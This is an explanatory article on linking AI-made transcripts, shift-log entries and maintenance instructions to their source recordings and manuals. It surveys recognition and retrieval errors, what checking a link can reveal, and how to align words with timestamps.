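# Linking AI-written transcripts and maintenance instructions to their sources so that people can check them

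## What these records are and what a link to the source does

An operational record is a text that people who run or maintain equipment act on or rely on later, such as a control-room operator's shift log or a work order that sends a technician to a pump. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these records. AI systems now write some of them, either by transcribing recorded speech or by answering questions from a technical manual, and their mistakes usually look like the correct text around them. One remedy is a provenance link, which connects a statement in the record to the stretch of audio or passage of text that supposedly supports it, so that a person can check the statement.

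Here, the source is the original recording or approved document from which the AI system made the record. A transcript is not a source, even when somebody writes a summary from it.

### Records made from speech

The simplest record of this kind is a transcript of a radio call, telephone call or meeting. Operators, or language models they use, then write shorter texts from the transcript, such as log entries, minutes and summaries.

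The purposes of a log have changed little since the U.S. Department of Energy described them for its contractors in the *Guide to Good Practices for Logkeeping* (1993), although the guide was written for bound ledgers and waterproof black ink. The incoming shift reads the log to learn the state of the equipment. Investigators use it to trace what led up to an unusual event, and engineers use it to track how components perform. The department also treats the log as a legal record, to be kept for the expected life of the facility.

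The guide's sample log includes a mistake and its correction. At 22:54 an operator writes that maintenance has finished work on process cooling water Pump 3. The operator who relieves him at 00:03 corrects this at 00:45, writing that the finished work was on Pump 1 and that work on Pump 3 is still going on. For almost two hours, anyone who relied on the log alone could have thought Pump 3 was ready to run while it was still under repair. The log was not the only barrier, because both pumps were still tagged out at the shift change, which means they carried tags forbidding anyone to operate them. A person wrote the wrong number here, but a speech recogniser that misheard the digit would produce the same entry.

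A wrong pump number can do more harm after the shift ends, because engineers now mine logs for data on equipment reliability. In *Automated Knowledge Extraction from Plant Records to Support Predictive Maintenance*, Mandelli, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Idaho National Laboratory mined records from the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation, including operators' shift logs. Their software matches a piece of text to a component in a model of the plant and attaches the reported anomaly to that component. To suggest causes, it then looks for other anomalies that are close in time and connected through the model. An entry with Pump 3 in place of Pump 1 would put the event in the wrong pump's history and start the search for causes in the wrong place, and an analyst reading the result years later would not have heard the original call.

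Other groups are doing similar work. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (Malyi, Shek and Biscaya, 2025) applies language models to the free text that turbine crews write. *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Sohag and colleagues, 2026) extracts causes from failure reports of US nuclear plants. Failures there are so rare that analysts also want to learn from near misses, and with so little data, one misattributed event has a larger effect on the results. *A knowledge informed large language model framework* (2025) describes a search through 10,928 events for shutdown initiating events, which are disturbances that begin while a reactor is already shut down or at low power, such as a loss of cooling. A prescreening stage excluded more than 97% of the other events, and the language model classified shutdown initiating events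 with an average accuracy of 95.1%. These figures don't measure whether the event descriptions themselves were accurate.

In some workplaces people speak mostly in codes and set phrases, so there is little context to reveal a transcription error. In *Towards automatic inspection of nuclear fuel elements in spent fuel pools*, Segovia, Ramos and colleagues use speech recognition to turn the component codes that an operator reads aloud into a map of what each cell of the pool holds. RSSB's *Using artificial intelligence to improve the monitoring and evaluation of safety* describes software that transcribes and assesses safety-critical railway calls, because staff who do this by hand get through only a small share of them. An error in one of those transcripts could count against a worker who said the right thing.

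### Instructions made from documents

The second kind of record tells a technician what to do. It may be an answer to a question, a list of task steps or a work order. In aircraft maintenance, a technician gets a work order from a supervisor, then finds the procedure in the manufacturer's manual or other approved data (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Technician Search Burden*). Finding it is slow. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time searching, and one connector on an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Some technicians start work without reading the whole procedure.

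In the nuclear industry, AI assistants that find the right page and write out the steps are past the pilot stage. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports the fleetwide release of a tool for searching industry documents, and World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes a related product that connects to a plant's own procedures and maintenance history. Work orders are another intended use. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) matched AI functions such as classification and guidance to the individual decisions in nuclear work management, and found that data were inconsistent and results changed with the wording of the prompt.

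Technicians act on maintenance instructions soon after reading them. A technician may ask for a torque value and apply it a minute later, whereas a log entry often waits for the next shift, and several people may read it before anyone acts on it. If the value is wrong, or the instructions omit a step that isolates the power, the first sign of the error can be a damaged part or an injured person. The instructions then become part of the maintenance history, where the analysts described in the previous section will find them.

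### From recording to summary

Speech recognition software cuts the audio into short stretches and converts each into numbers that record how loud each frequency is from moment to moment. In widely used current recognisers, a neural network trained on many hours of speech paired with transcripts uses these numbers and the words it has already produced to compute which word is likely to come next. It adds that word and repeats the calculation. Because the preceding words influence the choice, the text stays fluent where the audio is poor. It can also contain unfounded text, meaning text with no basis in the source, which many people call hallucination.

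Two further steps matter for links. Time alignment gives each transcribed word or phrase its start and end time in the recording. Speaker labelling, also called diarisation, attributes each stretch of speech to a speaker. Some recognisers do one or both steps, and others rely on a separate program.

A language model can then write a summary, given the transcript and an instruction as text. It generates the summary piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. One sentence of the summary may combine remarks made an hour apart, and the procedure doesn't record which remarks went into which sentence.

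An experiment in Sweden shows that a transcript can lose its connection to the audio as soon as the software writes it. In *Using Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Work in Municipal Emergency Operations Centers*, Borglund, Granholm and colleagues (2025) recorded the crisis staffs of three municipalities in two 90-minute tabletop exercises about suspected sabotage of a water tower. They transcribed the six recordings with Whisper, a free speech recogniser from OpenAI, and gave the text to the chatbot ChatGPT-4. Whisper's output for each recording included a plain text file without times, two subtitle files with times, and a file with times, confidence scores and details of each segment. The researchers used the plain text to ask what had happened, but they needed the times to find out how long a municipality had taken to activate its emergency water supply.

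The choice of file therefore determines whether a summary can be linked to the recording. A summary written from the plain text can at best refer back to words in the transcript, so a reader who doubts a sentence has to search through 90 minutes of audio. This part of the finding should apply to any control room, since it depends on file formats and not on who is talking. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about accuracy, because the researchers judged the transcripts by reading them, without measuring errors, and the municipal staff had not yet given their view.

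The connection can also break before transcription starts. Borglund and colleagues first used an audio editor to reduce noise in the recordings. Noise reduction doesn't change the timing, but if someone also cuts out a silence, everything after it moves earlier. A link that uses timestamps from the cleaned file then opens the original recording at the wrong words.

A less obvious problem arises when a link leads to another AI-written record instead of the original source. In the exercise, a witness had seen a car, probably a sedan, leave the water tower at high speed, and ChatGPT-4 could find this detail on request. A link from its answer to the transcript lets a reader confirm that the transcript contains the detail. But because the transcript is also AI-written, the reader needs a link to the recording to learn what people in the room said about the car.

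### From manual to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first finds passages in a document collection, and a language model then answers from them. Ha and colleagues built such a system for the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, using a 961-page maintenance manual as the collection. A model converts an image of each page into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the content is similar, and the system stores them. When someone asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and picks the five pages that match best. The language model GPT-4.1 then receives the question and the five page images and writes the answer.

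The researchers tested retrieval on 400 questions written by another language model and reviewed by four maintenance specialists. The system ranked about 69% of the correct pages first and about 93% in the top five. No technician used it on a job, so these numbers measure how well it finds pages, not what happens when technicians use it in a hangar.

The connection to the source is exact up to retrieval, because the system holds the page numbers. It weakens when the language model starts writing, because the model draws on all five pages and on its training, with no record of which passage led to which sentence. When asked about fuel injection nozzles, the model gave a correct note with the reference "Image 1, Section 8.B.(1)". "Image 1" is the position of a page in that batch of five, so software can match it to a page of the manual only if the system stores the batch.

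The system also produces heatmaps that mark which regions of a page match the words of the question. These help explain why the system retrieved the page, but they do not link the statements in the answer to any source.

Neither chain links individual statements to their sources by itself, so a designer has to add the links. The language model can name a passage as it writes, or a second program can search the source for a match afterwards. Either way, the links are guesses by software and can be wrong, as the sentences can.

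### The parts of a provenance link

A usable link has three parts: the statement, the location in the source, and the version of the source.

What counts as one statement is not obvious. In the U.S. Department of Energy's sample log, a single entry reports that a pump's packing is leaking at 3 to 5 gallons a minute against a limit of 1, that the cause appears to be packing failure, and that another pump has taken over. A reader may want to check only the leak rate, but if the whole entry has one link, they can't tell which of these claims it covers.

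For a recording, the location is a start time and an end time, with the channel if there were several. For a document, it might be a section, a page and a step. A technician given only a page number could look in the wrong place. In the Cessna manual, for example, one drawing of a cabin door is on page 204 of its section and page 788 of the PDF file.

The version identifies the audio file or document revision that the location refers to. After a publisher revises a manual, the same page number can hold a different procedure. Version differs from effectivity, which is the list of serial numbers, models or configurations to which an instruction applies. The Cessna manual covers aircraft from 1996 onwards, so even its newest revision is the wrong document for an aircraft built in 1975.

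Links also differ in granularity, the size of the piece they point to. A link to the whole 961-page manual leaves the reader to search all of it, while a link to a page, a passage or a phrase leaves progressively less to read. But a link can be too narrow. The manual gives a torque range of 450 to 500 inch-pounds for a certain half-inch tube fitting, in a table under a heading for steel tubing and steel inserts. A link to the number alone would hide the heading, which shows when the range applies. Similarly, a link to two seconds of audio can cut off the "not yet" that came just before.

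### Does it open, does it support, is it true?

People easily confuse three questions about a link: whether it opens the right place, whether that place supports the statement, and whether the source is correct. Each question needs different evidence to answer.

Software can do much of the work of checking that a link opens at the right place. It can test whether the cited page exists in the stated revision, or whether the cited time falls within the recording. A person sometimes has to check that the link leads to the intended place and not a neighbouring one.

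A linked source supports a statement if the source, read or heard alone, establishes it. Ha and colleagues report a case in which this support was missing. They asked how to remove a VHF antenna, a radio aerial on the fuselage. The procedure is on page 337 of the manual, but the system retrieved page 338, which has only a drawing of the installation, and four other pages. The model wrote a confident list of steps with references to the figures, beginning with disconnecting the coaxial cable and then removing the screws. In the manual, the technician first sets the master switch to off, then removes four screws and washers, and pulls the antenna away to reach the connector. A link to page 338 would open and show the right antenna, which might satisfy a technician in a hurry, but the drawing does not establish the order of the steps. The missing master switch step is even harder to notice,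 because the answer contains no statement about it to link.

For the last question, suppose someone had recorded the call about the cooling water pump and a recogniser had written the 22:54 entry. If the caller said "Pump 1", a person who followed the link would hear the error at once. But if the caller misspoke and said "Pump 3", the link would open at the right second and the audio would support the false entry. The sample log doesn't show where the slip occurred. The operator who corrected it had confirmation from the shift supervisor, which is evidence from outside the record and its source. A misprinted torque value in an approved manual would also need an outside check, perhaps with the manufacturer.

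## Which errors the links are meant to catch

A provenance link helps people catch only the errors they can see or hear after opening it. A wrong pump number is easy to catch, but if a transcript leaves out a warning, there is no statement to click on. Most errors fall between these extremes, and whether a checker catches them depends on how much of the source the link opens and what the checker already knows.

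### One missing word

In an invented example, a grid controller tells a technician at a substation, "Do not close breaker four one two." The speech recogniser drops the "not", so the transcript reads "Do close breaker four one two." Anyone on the next shift who acts on the transcript could energise a line while a crew is working on it.

The standard measure of transcription accuracy barely registers this. Word error rate, or WER, adds up the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I) and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

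WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the transcript of a 1,000-word conversation has only one word error, its word error rate is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. That would be an excellent score for any recogniser, even though the error makes the instruction mean the opposite of what the controller said.

A harmless transcript can score worse. Suppose the recogniser keeps the "not" but writes the breaker number as "412". A word-by-word comparison counts one substitution and two deletions, because three spoken words have become one written item, and the error rate is 0.3%. Many benchmarks convert numbers to a common form to avoid this. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, left the numbers as written when they tested eleven current recognisers on 106 English messages read by one speaker. Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers that the script gave in digits, and each counted as an error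 even though the number was right.

Speech recognisers have reversed what speakers meant. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, told a House of Lords committee about a recogniser that transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement. She expects errors that make sense in context and sound like the original to be the hardest to spot.

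Counting facts is a better measure of what matters in a transcript than counting words. *AegisVox* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 390 medical conversations totalling 63.6 hours, none of them with real patients. The language model GPT-5.4 broke saved machine transcripts of the conversations into 25,778 checkable facts, such as that a patient denies a penicillin allergy. The researchers then transcribed the original audio again, and GPT-5.4 judged that the new transcripts fully preserved 24,998 of the facts, or 96.97%.

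This does not mean that the transcripts were 97% accurate. The same recogniser appears to have produced both sets of transcripts, so a dose that it misheard the same way twice counts as preserved. A fact that the first transcript missed never entered the list. Some of the 780 facts that failed may have failed because the language model judged inconsistently. The method applies to a control room better than the number does. An engineer could listen to a few recordings, list the breaker numbers, equipment states and permissions, and count how many the transcripts get right.

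### Digits and identifiers

A wrong identifier sends an otherwise correct instruction to the wrong place. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the consequences of each kind of mistake in air traffic control. An error in a call sign, the name an aircraft uses on the radio, can give a clearance to the wrong aircraft. A wrong runway or taxiway can put an aircraft on a runway without authorisation, and a missed restriction can cancel an order to stop short of a runway. Breaker numbers, valve tags and track sections serve the same purpose as these identifiers in other control rooms.

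A missing word in a number can do as much harm as a wrong one. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three automated systems that negotiate prices by telephone, and counted errors in sums of money separately from the overall word error rate because those errors cost money. If a recogniser dropped "quinientos" (five hundred) from "dieciocho mil quinientos", an offer of 18,500 would become 18,000. Both are believable prices, so someone reading the transcript would have no reason to suspect that a word is missing.

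Speech recognisers have particular trouble with words that are hard to predict from context. All the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested got names right less often than other words. The gap was largest for Deepgram, which got 81.4% of names right and 91.1% of other words. It was also the only gap that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even this gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to the word error rate. The names were of people, products and apps, but a valve tag is just as hard to guess from the rest of a sentence.

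Technical terms cause similar trouble. Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026), in *Stan*, transcribed chemical engineering lectures with Whisper, which consistently wrote "GASB" for "fugacity", a standard quantity in thermodynamics. It also turned the Antoine equation into the "Anaconda equation". Results improved a lot once the researchers supplied a list of expected terms, although some names were still garbled.

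Speech recognisers make far more errors on real radio traffic than on clear dictation. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, they had error rates between 3.9% and 13.6% on messages read in a quiet room. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports rates of 14.85% and 20.02% on two collections of air traffic recordings, for a version of Whisper already trained on such speech. Many of the remaining errors were in long call signs and place names. In *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe on 250 calls that pilots made near an airport without a control tower. Its word error rate was 60.55%, which fell to 33.97% when the researchers gave it the airport's name, its runway numbers, common phrases, sample calls and a list of the aircraft nearby.

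*SigmaCollab* (2025) reports an average transcription error rate of 20.2% per session for people talking to an AI assistant about a physical task as they did it. The system used one of the smallest versions of Whisper, so a current recogniser should do better.

None of these tests covered railway or power-grid speech. Like air traffic calls, railway and power-grid calls use short phrases and many identifiers, so the air traffic results are probably a better guide than the dictation results. But recording quality varies so much that an operator would have to measure its own error rate.

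Poor audio is also where listening helps most. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared human listeners with recognisers on simulated emergency-service radio. People transcribed more accurately than every recogniser tested, and the difference was most obvious when transmission errors came in long bursts. So a checker who opens the link may well hear a digit that the recogniser missed.

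### Speech that never reaches the transcript

Mansoor and colleagues found some of the largest differences between recognisers in how many words they left out. On messages read in a quiet room, every system missed between 1.1% and 2.7% of the words. On 16 messages that the same person whispered, four systems missed 26 to 32%, while the others missed at most 3%. In recordings of 107 other people whispering, the same four missed 7 to 31%.

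Operators seldom whisper, but they do talk over each other. The researchers also tested speech recorded by a distant microphone while several people talked in the background. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. Harrington reports that, in her own work, recognisers have skipped whole passages of overlapping speech that a person could easily make out.

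Some speech is lost before it reaches the recogniser. Many applications use a voice activity detector, a small program that decides which stretches of audio contain speech, and discard the rest. When Mansoor and colleagues put such a detector in front of Whisper, Whisper's word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. People may blame the recogniser for the missing words, but replacing it will not restore them.

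A missing ending is especially easy to overlook. Two of the recognisers cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages, and the remaining text showed no gap. For example, "Close valve six when the pressure drops below two bar" could become "Close valve six". Someone who followed a link from the shortened sentence to the recording would hear the condition only if playback continued past the last transcribed word. If the transcript omits the whole call, it has no sentence to link to the recording.

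### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers also add words that nobody said. In the best-known study, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, as Zolkepli recounts in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for instance because it contained violence or made up connections between people or things. The problem was worse for speakers who paused longer.

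The 1% is a share of recordings of people talking. The rate is many times higher on audio with no speech. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of a silent room and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds. These tests ran without one of Whisper's usual safeguards, which retries doubtful passages with different settings. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), other researchers had found that the same model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs. The rate clearly depends heavily on the sounds and settings.

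Newer recognisers still produce text from audio that contains no speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of noise-only files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The test files differed from Zolkepli's, so these figures don't show how much better than Whisper the newer systems are.

How often this happens in a control room depends on what gets recorded. A room microphone that runs all shift picks up hours of ventilation noise and alarms, whereas a radio recorder that starts with each transmission picks up much less. Zolkepli also searched real recordings for obvious failures, either long runs of repeated text or words transcribed where a detector found no voice. The search found them in 2.94% of clips from meetings with distant microphones and 0.39% of clips from conference calls. It would have missed unfounded text in the middle of real speech.

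Much of the added text is stock phrases such as "thank you for watching", which an operator would recognise as nonsense. Repeated acknowledgements are also common and are more dangerous, because an "okay" that nobody said, placed after an instruction, looks like confirmation that someone received it.

In one 55-minute lecture, Furst and Venkateshwaran found four loops in which the recogniser repeated the same text, including the name "Elizabeth" 37 times in a row across 50.5 seconds. The repeated segments followed each other without gaps, each with a made-up duration of exactly one second. A program can find this pattern without the audio. But students were sometimes speaking quietly during a loop, and deleting it does not restore what they said. After the researchers changed the recogniser's settings and added a cleaning step, they found one loop in 35.7 hours of lectures.

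Training a model to suppress unfounded text can make it omit more speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio, and it wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people had spoken, against 69.8% for the base model. That may be worse for a linked record, because a checker who opens the link for unfounded text will hear silence, but omitted speech has no link to open. Zolkepli's own best version avoided this trade-off in these tests, writing words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovering 82.7% of spoken phrases. Its training included both silence and recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to make up.

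### Speakers, order and decisions

A transcript can have every word right and still attribute a statement to the wrong person. If the technician said "isolation confirmed" but the transcript puts it under the controller's name, the record wrongly shows that the controller made the check.

In *AI vs. human transcription*, Piza and Reid of Northeastern University compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 police body-camera videos, about 23 hours from 73 incidents. The AI transcripts captured much of the same wording, as measured by text similarity, but were noticeably worse at identifying speakers and matching them to their words, especially when many people were involved. The same problem arises in a control room with one shared microphone. Recording each radio or telephone line on its own channel already separates most of the speakers.

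A background voice can also enter the record as if it were part of the conversation. Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) describes a scene in Utah where a body camera picked up dialogue from the film *The Princess and the Frog*, and the police report that AI software drafted from the recording stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Instructions from a neighbouring desk or a training video could enter a shift log in the same way, and would sound much more plausible.

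Software can also identify a speaker correctly using evidence that is not in the recording. When Sangeetha and colleagues gave a language model background information, including a list of nearby aircraft, it named the calling aircraft correctly in 94.8% of calls, up from 63.6%. But a pilot may say only "Skyhawk", the name of a common aircraft model. If the record then gives the full registration number, the audio alone doesn't support it, so the record needs a second link to the list of aircraft.

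The order of events can change too. If two channels overlap, a transcript may place "isolation confirmed" before "starting work" when the technician had started first. An investigator would draw the wrong conclusion from two accurately transcribed sentences. Some recognisers offer a setting that removes hesitations and self-corrections. "Open valve six, correction, valve nine" then becomes "Open valve nine", which is what the speaker meant, but the record no longer shows that anyone first heard "six".

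A summary can also present a suggestion as a decision. Suppose an engineer says, "We could take feeder seven out on Thursday," and the summary reads, "Feeder seven will be out on Thursday." A planner may book a crew for work that nobody approved. A checker who plays only the linked sentence will hear "could" but cannot tell whether the summary is wrong, because the group may have agreed to the plan ten minutes later.

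### Errors in maintenance instructions

An instruction from a manual can be wrong in a single unit. In another invented example, the manual gives 25 N·m (newton-metres) for the bolts on a pump cover, and the assistant writes 25 lb·ft (pound-feet). One pound-foot is about 1.356 N·m, so the technician applies

25 × 1.356 ≈ 33.9 N·m,

which is 36% too tight. The force on a bolt rises roughly in proportion to the torque. If the correct value loads the bolt to 75% of what it can bear without permanent stretching, the wrong one takes it to about 102%. The opposite mistake, writing newton-metres where the manual has pound-feet, leaves the bolts 26% too loose. A program that checks only whether the number 25 appears in the manual would accept both.

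An instruction can match the manual exactly and still be wrong for the job if it applies to different equipment, which is an error of effectivity. For example, a manual may have one procedure for valve actuators up to serial number 500 and another for later ones, which have a stronger spring. A technician working on number 612 who receives the procedure for the earlier actuators may release the spring without the right tool. Checking the linked page may not reveal the error, because the page contains every step as written and the serial numbers may be several pages away.

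A superseded revision causes a similar problem. After a series of bearing failures, a manufacturer might shorten a greasing interval from 1,000 hours to 500. If the assistant's collection still holds the old revision, the assistant will answer 1,000 hours and link to a real page that supports that answer. The technician needs the current revision number from another source to notice the error.

A dropped step can be hard to spot when the other steps are correct, as with the master switch step in the antenna instructions, and a missing caution is just as hard to spot. The checker might notice the omission if the link opens the whole procedure, but probably not if it opens only the matching sentence.

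Language models can also make up part numbers that follow the manufacturer's usual pattern. If no part has that number, the job is delayed. The worst case is that the number belongs to a similar seal made of a material that the hydraulic fluid will damage. This error is comparatively easy to catch because the reader only has to check whether the number appears on the linked page.

### What opening a link can reveal

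Omissions are one of three kinds of error that remain hard to catch however well the links work. Links from the record lead only to the sources for what it already contains, so to find an omission, someone has to start from the source and look for what the record lacks.

The system may also fail to retrieve the relevant document. Between revisions of the manual, a manufacturer might issue a service bulletin that lowers the torque for the pump-cover bolts to 20 N·m. If the assistant answers 25 N·m from the manual alone, a technician who opens the link will see the same figure and have no reason to look further. Checking the link also won't reveal a mistake in the source itself, because the record matches the source.

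The table assumes that the link opens at the right place and that the checker compares it carefully with the statement.

| Error | What the checker sees or hears | Can the link reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Records of speech** | | |
| Wrong digit or identifier | A different number from the one in the record | Yes, if the audio is clear enough |
| Lost "not" | The full instruction, including "not" | Yes, if playback starts early enough |
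| Invented speech | Silence, noise or unrelated speech | Yes |
| Repeated loop | Silence, noise or quiet speech under the repeated text | Yes, and the pattern in the text usually shows it first |
| Wrong speaker | The right words in another person's voice | Only if the checker knows the voices or the channels are separate |
| Wrong order | The right words at each link | Only if the checker compares the times of several links |
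| Proposal written as a decision | "We could", or a question | Usually, but a later agreement may lie outside the linked stretch |
| Omitted speech | Nothing, unless a neighbouring link plays past its own words | Usually not |
| **Maintenance instructions** | | |
| Wrong value or unit | A different value or unit in the manual | Yes |
| Wrong effectivity | Text that matches the instruction | Only if the link also shows the effectivity and the checker knows the serial number or configuration |
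| Superseded revision | Text that matches the instruction | Only if the checker compares the revision with a current list |
| Dropped caution or step | The missing text, if the link opens enough of the procedure | Sometimes |
| Invented part number | A page with a different number or none | Yes |
| Relevant document never retrieved | Matching text from another document | No |
| **Either kind of record** | | |
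| Mistake in the source | A source that agrees with the record | No, unless the checker recognises the mistake from other knowledge |

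## Linking a transcript to the original recording

A reader can use a link to catch a wrong breaker number in a transcript only if the recording still exists and the link opens it at the right second. Both depend on decisions that the control room makes before transcription begins.

### Separate channels and one clock

Air traffic facilities in the United States already record audio in a way that suits linking, although the rules do not mention AI. *Section 4. Recorders*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's standing orders, requires facilities to record each operating position, which is a desk from which one controller works. All the headset audio from a position goes on a single channel. If a facility sometimes splits a combined position in two, each half gets its own channel.

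This separates the audio of neighbouring desks, but it does not separate a controller's voice from the pilots' voices, because they reach the same headset and so the same channel.

The FAA also requires a time source for every voice recorder and forbids a second one on the same machine. Clocks drift apart quickly. One that runs 20 parts per million fast, which is ordinary for cheap quartz, gains

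86,400 s × 0.00002 ≈ 1.7 s

every day. If nobody corrects them, two recorders could disagree by most of a minute after a month, and a transcript that merges their channels would put answers before questions. A control room with several recorders should therefore set them all from one clock.

A link needs both the time of day, which the log uses, and the number of seconds since the audio file began, which the player uses. If the recorder runs continuously, the time of day is the file's start time plus those seconds. A recorder that runs only during transmissions leaves out the silences, so it has to save the time of day for each transmission.

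If a recorder misses audio, no later step can replace it. FAA facilities must check their recorders at least every 26 hours. When a recorder is out of service, managers must ensure that, as far as possible, staff keep a written record of all clearances to aircraft flying under instrument rules. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has a standard for maintaining voice recorders so that a fault doesn't destroy evidence.

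### An untouched copy of the audio

Before transcription starts, the storage system should save the audio exactly as the recorder produced it, under an identifier that it never reuses. It should also compute a checksum, a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters. When someone later opens a link to the recording, the software computes the checksum again. If the two strings match, the file is the one that the system stored.

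A matching checksum doesn't show that the recording is complete or that its clock was right. It also offers little protection if the same person can replace both the audio and the stored checksum, so the checksum should be kept in a separate system.

Compressing an audio file changes its checksum, even if nobody can hear the difference. A compressed or noise-reduced copy therefore needs its own identifier and checksum, along with a record of which original it came from and how its timestamps match the original's.

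### Matching words to times

An early speech recogniser for rocket launches shows how software can tell when someone said a word. *Automatic speech recognition for launch control center communication using recurrent neural networks* (2018) describes a neural network that Yun, Osborne and colleagues built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At each short time step, the network computed a probability for every letter of the alphabet, a space and a blank. When someone said "tanker", the most likely letters were TTTAAANKKER, and a later stage merged the repeats into TANKER. Merging removes the timing, but software can recover it from the raw output because each letter there occupies known time steps.

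Forced alignment uses similar probabilities to place words that a recogniser has already written. The program takes the text as given and decides only where each word begins and ends. Suppose the text is "four one", the audio lasts five steps, and a network has computed how well each step fits each word:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits "four" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
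| Fits "one" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The program tries each possible boundary and multiplies the values along the way. If "four" ends after step 3, the product is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31.

Putting the boundary after step 2 gives about 0.21, and the other two boundaries give less than 0.1. The program therefore puts the boundary after step 3. Real programs use individual speech sounds and many more steps, but they compare boundaries in the same way.

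Whisper gives only rough timestamps by itself. Segovia and colleagues describe two programs that improve on them. WhisperX splits the audio into pieces of about 30 seconds, cutting where there is little speech, and then runs forced alignment with a second network. The researchers chose whisper-timestamped, which doesn't need a second network. As Whisper writes each word, it weights some parts of the audio more than others, and whisper-timestamped uses those weights to locate the word with dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses one sequence until it best resembles another, so a drawn-out "nooow" still matches "now".

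Numbers are particularly hard for forced alignment because the text has to match what people said. If the transcript has "412", a program must first turn it into words. If it produces "four hundred and twelve" when the controller said "four one two", the aligner will search for sounds that aren't in the recording. Whisper also tends to drop hesitations and repeated words, which leaves stretches of speech with no text to match.

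### When the times are wrong

Forced alignment gives every word in the text a time, including words that nobody said. For example, the recogniser might add an "okay" after an instruction, where the audio has only fan noise. The word fits badly everywhere, but the program still picks the best place, which may well be the pause after the instruction, where a real acknowledgement would come. The resulting time looks normal, and only the alignment score shows the poor fit, so the system should store the score with each word and flag low ones. Noise and strong accents also lower the score, so a flagged word may be correct and should be checked against the recording.

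If the recogniser drops a word, the audio for that word usually ends up in the time span of a neighbouring word. If it transcribes "Do not close breaker four one two" as "Do close breaker four one two", the span for "Do" could be twice as long as it should be. This helps the checker, because anyone who plays the whole sentence will hear the "not".

When two people talk at once on the same channel, the transcript still has to list their words one after another. The aligner then places some words too early or too late, and may match one person's word to the other's voice. Separate channels prevent this as long as each microphone picks up only one speaker.

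Clipped radio speech is more dangerous. If a controller says "do not close breaker four one two" but starts talking just before the transmitter switches on, the radio recording might begin at "close breaker". The transcript and the audio would then both contain the opposite instruction. A recording from the controller's microphone might still have the first words, which is a good reason to record there as well as on the radio channel.

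Small timing errors can also add up. Whisper processes long recordings in windows and uses the times it predicts in one window to set where the next begins. Segovia and colleagues warn that this can cause severe drift. An error of 0.2 seconds in every 30-second window, always in the same direction, would reach 24 seconds after an hour. Tests on short recordings would not reveal this, so a test of the links should include the end of a long recording.

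### Spoken codes in Spanish fuel pools

Segovia and colleagues tested alignment on recordings of operators mapping spent fuel pools at Spanish nuclear plants. One crew moves an underwater camera from cell to cell. At the edge of the pool, an operator watches the picture and reads out each cell's position and the component's code, while others type the codes and compare them with the plant's existing map. The researchers wanted to use the audio as another check. Most of them were at the fuel company ENUSA, which paid for the study.

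Their program looks for keywords that the operator always says, such as "posición" and "elemento", and assembles the code from the words that follow. In recordings from five plants, it got between 98.6% and 99.6% of the codes right. With about 1,000 fuel elements at each plant, a complete map would contain roughly 4 to 14 wrong codes. The word error rate was much higher, at 7.7% of 2,369 words, but most of these errors were spellings such as "alfa" for "alpha", which the program can easily correct.

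The researchers also compared when each code began in the audio with when software found it in the video. At one plant the difference averaged only 0.2 seconds, but its standard deviation was 41.1 seconds, because large differences in both directions cancelled out in the average. Even at the best plant, the standard deviation was 5.8 seconds. Some of this spread may come from operators reading a code well before or after the camera shows it clearly, rather than from misalignment. Either way, a link from a spoken code to the video can miss the right cell if it allows only a few seconds on each side.

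The pool recordings also had one speaker, a small vocabulary and long silences. Results from a busy control room would probably be worse.

### Naming the speaker

Speaker labelling usually starts with a program that represents the voice in each stretch of speech as a list of numbers and groups stretches with similar numbers under labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2". The names have to come from another source, such as the channel, the shift roster or a call sign the person used.

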